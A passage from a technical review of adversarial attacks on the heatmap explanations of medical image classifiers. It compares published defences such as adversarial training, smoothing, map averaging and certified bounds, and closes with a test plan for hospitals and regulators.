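where δ is the attacker's perturbation and H here contains the second derivatives of the loss. The middle term grows with the slope and the last with the curvature, so training tends to reduce both. Dombrowski and colleagues' curvature bound suggests that a flatter score should also make the heatmap steadier.

But training reduces curvature mainly in the directions that raise the loss. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes a map most often differs from the one that changes the label most, so some of the curvature that affects the explanation may remain.

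The earlier two-feature model, f = 3 + 0.01 sin(100x₁) + 0.1x₂, shows how. With the usual loss for a yes-or-no label, log(1 + e^(−f)), the loss at (0, 0) is 0.0486. If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.0157, the worst loss is 0.0491. Removing the ripple during training would barely lower that worst loss, yet a change of the same size takes feature 1's importance from 91% to zero.

### Better heatmaps and steadier heatmaps

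Medical studies report that networks trained this way have better heatmaps. Each study judged the maps differently.

| Study | Images | How the maps were judged | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margeloiu and colleagues | Skin lesions | By eye | Less sharp | Sharper, mostly inside the lesion |
| Han and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Six radiologists, 0 to 5 | 0.57 | 2.69 |
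| | Knee MRI | Same | 0.49 | 2.17 |
| | Lung CT | Same | 0.47 | 2.50 |
| Najafi and colleagues | Fracture X-rays | Share of surgeon-marked points in the top 15% of pixels | 26% | 63% |

None of these scores measures resistance to an explanation-only attack. A heatmap could cover the fracture perfectly on a clean X-ray and still move to the background after a change of two grey levels.

Margeloiu and colleagues found that the strength of the attacks used in training greatly affected the maps. Stronger attacks gave maps that matched the lesion better, but the strongest brought back some noise. This is the weakest of the three results because the researchers picked out the most coherent maps themselves.

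Han and colleagues provide stronger evidence, with 100 images of each type and six independent readers. They also compared adversarial training with training on random noise. One radiologist rated the maps from adversarial training at 2.14 and those from random noise at 1.14 and 1.35, so the attacks themselves seem to matter. Even the best average in the table, 2.69, lies between "doubtful moderate-degree correlation" with the disease and "definite partial correlation".

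In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) took networks that other researchers had made robust on everyday photographs and retrained only the final layer to detect fractures. The ordinary network's map covered 26% of the marked points, a little better than the 15% expected from highlighting pixels at random. With integrated gradients, its map covered 11%, which is worse than chance. The networks also differed in design, so robustness may not account for the whole gap between the robust and ordinary networks. Najafi and colleagues observed by eye that robust networks often still focused on the right anatomy under a label-flipping attack, but they didn't attack the maps directly.

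Boopathy and colleagues trained networks on digits and everyday photographs and ran separate attacks on the label and on the CAM map. The table gives their results for photographs from part of ImageNet. Rank correlation compares how the pixels rank by importance before and after the attack. It is 1 if the ranking stays the same and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training to keep the map steady |
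|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 77% | 79% | 66% |
| Accuracy under a label attack, 8/255 | 4% | 7% | 28% |
| Rank correlation under a map attack, 8/255 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Adversarial training clearly made the maps steadier. A correlation of 0.88 means that about 94% of pixel pairs kept their order, compared with about 84% for the ordinary network. However, the label had almost no protection against attacks of this strength, probably because the training attacks had changed each pixel by less than one grey level. So a network's explanation can be much better protected than its label.

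On digit images, protection for the label and the explanation failed together. After adversarial training with a budget of 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the correlation was 0.86 under a map attack of the same size. When the attack budget rose to 0.4, the correlation fell to 0.14 and accuracy under the label attack fell to zero. Adversarial training may therefore not protect against attacks slightly stronger than those used in training.

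These figures cover only CAM, which produces coarse maps, and the averages come from 200 test images. Boopathy and colleagues don't split the map results by whether the attack changed the predicted label. Their study shows that protecting the label can help the explanation, but it doesn't show how much a chest X-ray system would benefit.

### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training can make a classifier less accurate, because a network that ignores small changes may also miss small signs of disease. Han and colleagues found that accuracy fell clearly on their smaller MRI and CT datasets, and fell less with 191,027 chest X-rays.

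They largely removed this loss by giving the network two sets of batch normalisation settings, one for original images and one for attacked copies. Batch normalisation keeps the values inside a network in a similar range. On their own test sets, they found no significant difference in AUC between this robust network and an ordinary one. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the robust network did slightly worse for three findings, including an enlarged heart.

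The paper attributes the preserved accuracy to the settings for original images and the robustness to the settings for altered ones. A hospital can't tell which incoming X-rays an attacker has altered, so it doesn't know which settings to use. It should therefore measure both accuracy and robustness with the one set of settings it will use for patients.

### Defences aimed at the explanation

A developer can also protect the explanation directly. A fair test of this defence uses an attacker who knows about it, since an attack designed for the old system may fail only because the system has changed.

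**Training the map to stay steady** is the method in the last column of the table above. Boopathy and colleagues searched for the small image change that most moved the maps for the correct label and for likely wrong ones, then penalised the network for that movement. They tested the method by attacking the defended networks directly. The maps became steadier than with adversarial training, and the label became harder to flip. But accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 11 percentage points, which few hospitals would accept for a steadier heatmap. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, accuracy fell by only three points.

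Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing the activation function, by replacing ReLU with softplus, makes explanations harder to manipulate with attacks like theirs. The curvature of a softplus unit is at most β/4, so lowering β from 100 to 1 lowers this limit from 25 to 0.25. Attackers already use softplus to find their perturbations, so the defence works only if the curvature is low enough to leave them little to exploit.

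Using softplus throughout the classifier may change its accuracy, which then needs retesting. If the developer uses softplus only for the explanation, the label may stay the same, but the heatmap then describes a slightly different network. Rieger and Hansen (2020) object in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* that this defeats the purpose of an explanation.

Rieger and Hansen instead scale the maps from three explanation methods to the same total and average them. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with Dombrowski and colleagues' attack. An attack on one method often failed to carry over to another. When the attacker knew the network, the three methods and their proportions, the average still resisted the attack better than any single method they tested.

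This defence does not change the classifier, so its accuracy stays the same. The effect on faithfulness is less certain. Rieger and Hansen prove that the squared error of the average map is never larger than the average squared error of the individual methods. Suppose the true importance of a pixel is 4 and three methods give 2, 4 and 9. Their squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, which average 9.7. The average map gives 5, with a squared error of 1. This is lower than 9.7 but worse than the second method, which was exactly right.

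One of the three methods, guided backpropagation, is also a doubtful choice. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite earlier work that found guided backpropagation can act as an edge detector regardless of what the model has learned. Averaging it with better methods may add outlines that have little to do with the diagnosis. The defence also assumes that the attacker can't retrain the network. Rieger and Hansen note that attacks that change the model itself, like Heo and colleagues', carry over to all the methods considered.

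Chen and colleagues train the network to widen the most important features' lead over the rest and to make the gradient change more slowly. In the earlier example, a change of 0.01 was enough to swap the top two pixels. If training doubled the top pixel's lead and halved the rate at which that lead could shrink, the attacker would need a change of 0.04. They report that the top features become harder to displace while the classifier keeps its accuracy.

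Tests of this defence should use an attack that targets the pixel ranking directly, not the distance between maps. The defence may also suit some diseases better than others, because a small group of pixels should stand out clearly for a single nodule but not for fluid throughout both lungs.

**Prove a limit.** A certified bound covers every attack within a budget, including ones nobody has invented, so it doesn't matter what the attacker knows. Averaging the gradient over random copies of an image makes such a bound possible, as Agarwal and colleagues showed for a version of LIME. If the copies follow a bell curve of width σ, the averaged gradient can change by at most about

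0.8 · G · d / σ

where G is the largest gradient and d is the length of the perturbation. In the two-feature model, with σ = 0.5 and d = 0.0157, the limit is 0.025. The averaged gradient for feature 2 is 0.1 and for feature 1 is practically zero, so no attack of that size can change their order.

The same bound is nearly useless for images. Changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale X-ray by two grey levels gives a perturbation of length 448. To limit the change in the map to half of G, σ would have to be about 717 grey levels, nearly three times the full range from black to white. The copies would be essentially noise, so the map would explain nothing about the patient. A useful certificate would need more information about the particular network, or a much smaller limit on the perturbation.

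### Why one robustness score isn't enough

Elangovan and Ting show why publishing a single robustness score for a classifier's explanations could mislead. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia and tuberculosis, and compared each network's heatmaps before and after the final stage of training. The comparison covered only the 2,430 test images that every network labeled correctly both times.

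The table gives the overlap between the highlighted areas before and after that stage. An overlap of 1 means that the area didn't change.

| | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, although ResNet50V2 is the least stable with both. The difference can be larger for a particular disease. For COVID-19, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. A company could report whichever method made its product look better.

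The way the researchers measured overlap may account for part of the difference. They counted every pixel above 20% of the possible range as highlighted, so a method can get a higher overlap just by highlighting more of the image. Two areas that each cover 80% of an image must have an overlap of at least 0.6, even if their brightest points are far apart.

The experiment measured stability during training, not under attack, so it doesn't show which network would be hardest to attack. Repetto and colleagues' ranking of explanation methods under attack also depended on the measure and the type of image. Researchers who report a robustness score therefore need to specify the network, the explanation method, the attack and the measure.

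### What a hospital or regulator could test

The developer should test the exact version of the software that doctors will use, including any smoothing or averaging and the way the screen scales the heatmap. Elangovan and Ting urge regulators to require companies to name the explanation method in their applications. A test plan could include the following:

1. **Check the unaltered heatmaps.** Compare them with experts' markings and an average map, then randomise the network's parameters, as Arun and colleagues did. A heatmap that never changes would pass every stability test and be useless.
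2. **Attack the heatmap and keep the label.** Give the tester full knowledge of the network and its defences. Limit the change in the displayed probability to, say, two percentage points, and try budgets of one, two, four and eight grey levels. Use one attack that pushes the highlight away from the disease and another that pulls it to a believable wrong place. Report correctly and incorrectly labeled scans separately, with the worst results as well as the average.
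3. **Flip the label and keep the heatmap.** Count how many of these attacks get past the hospital's monitoring. A detector that has faced only ordinary label flips hasn't faced this attack.
4. **Repeat the measurements without an attacker.** Add random noise, compress the images and retrain the network. If these move the heatmap as much as an attack does, the hospital has a reliability problem that better security won't solve.

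The number of scans tested also matters. An attack that fails on all 300 correctly labeled scans in a test could still succeed on about 1% of such scans in practice.

After deployment, the hospital could keep a fixed set of scans with their approved heatmaps and run the model on them again after every update. This would catch a tampered model that changes heatmaps on ordinary images, even if its accuracy stayed the same. It wouldn't catch a backdoor that needs a trigger, or a change to one patient's X-ray on its way to the software. To detect altered X-rays, the hospital could have the scanner attach a digital signature to each image and the software check it before analyzing the image. Changing even one pixel after the scan would make the signature invalid, whether the attacker wanted to change the label or the heatmap.
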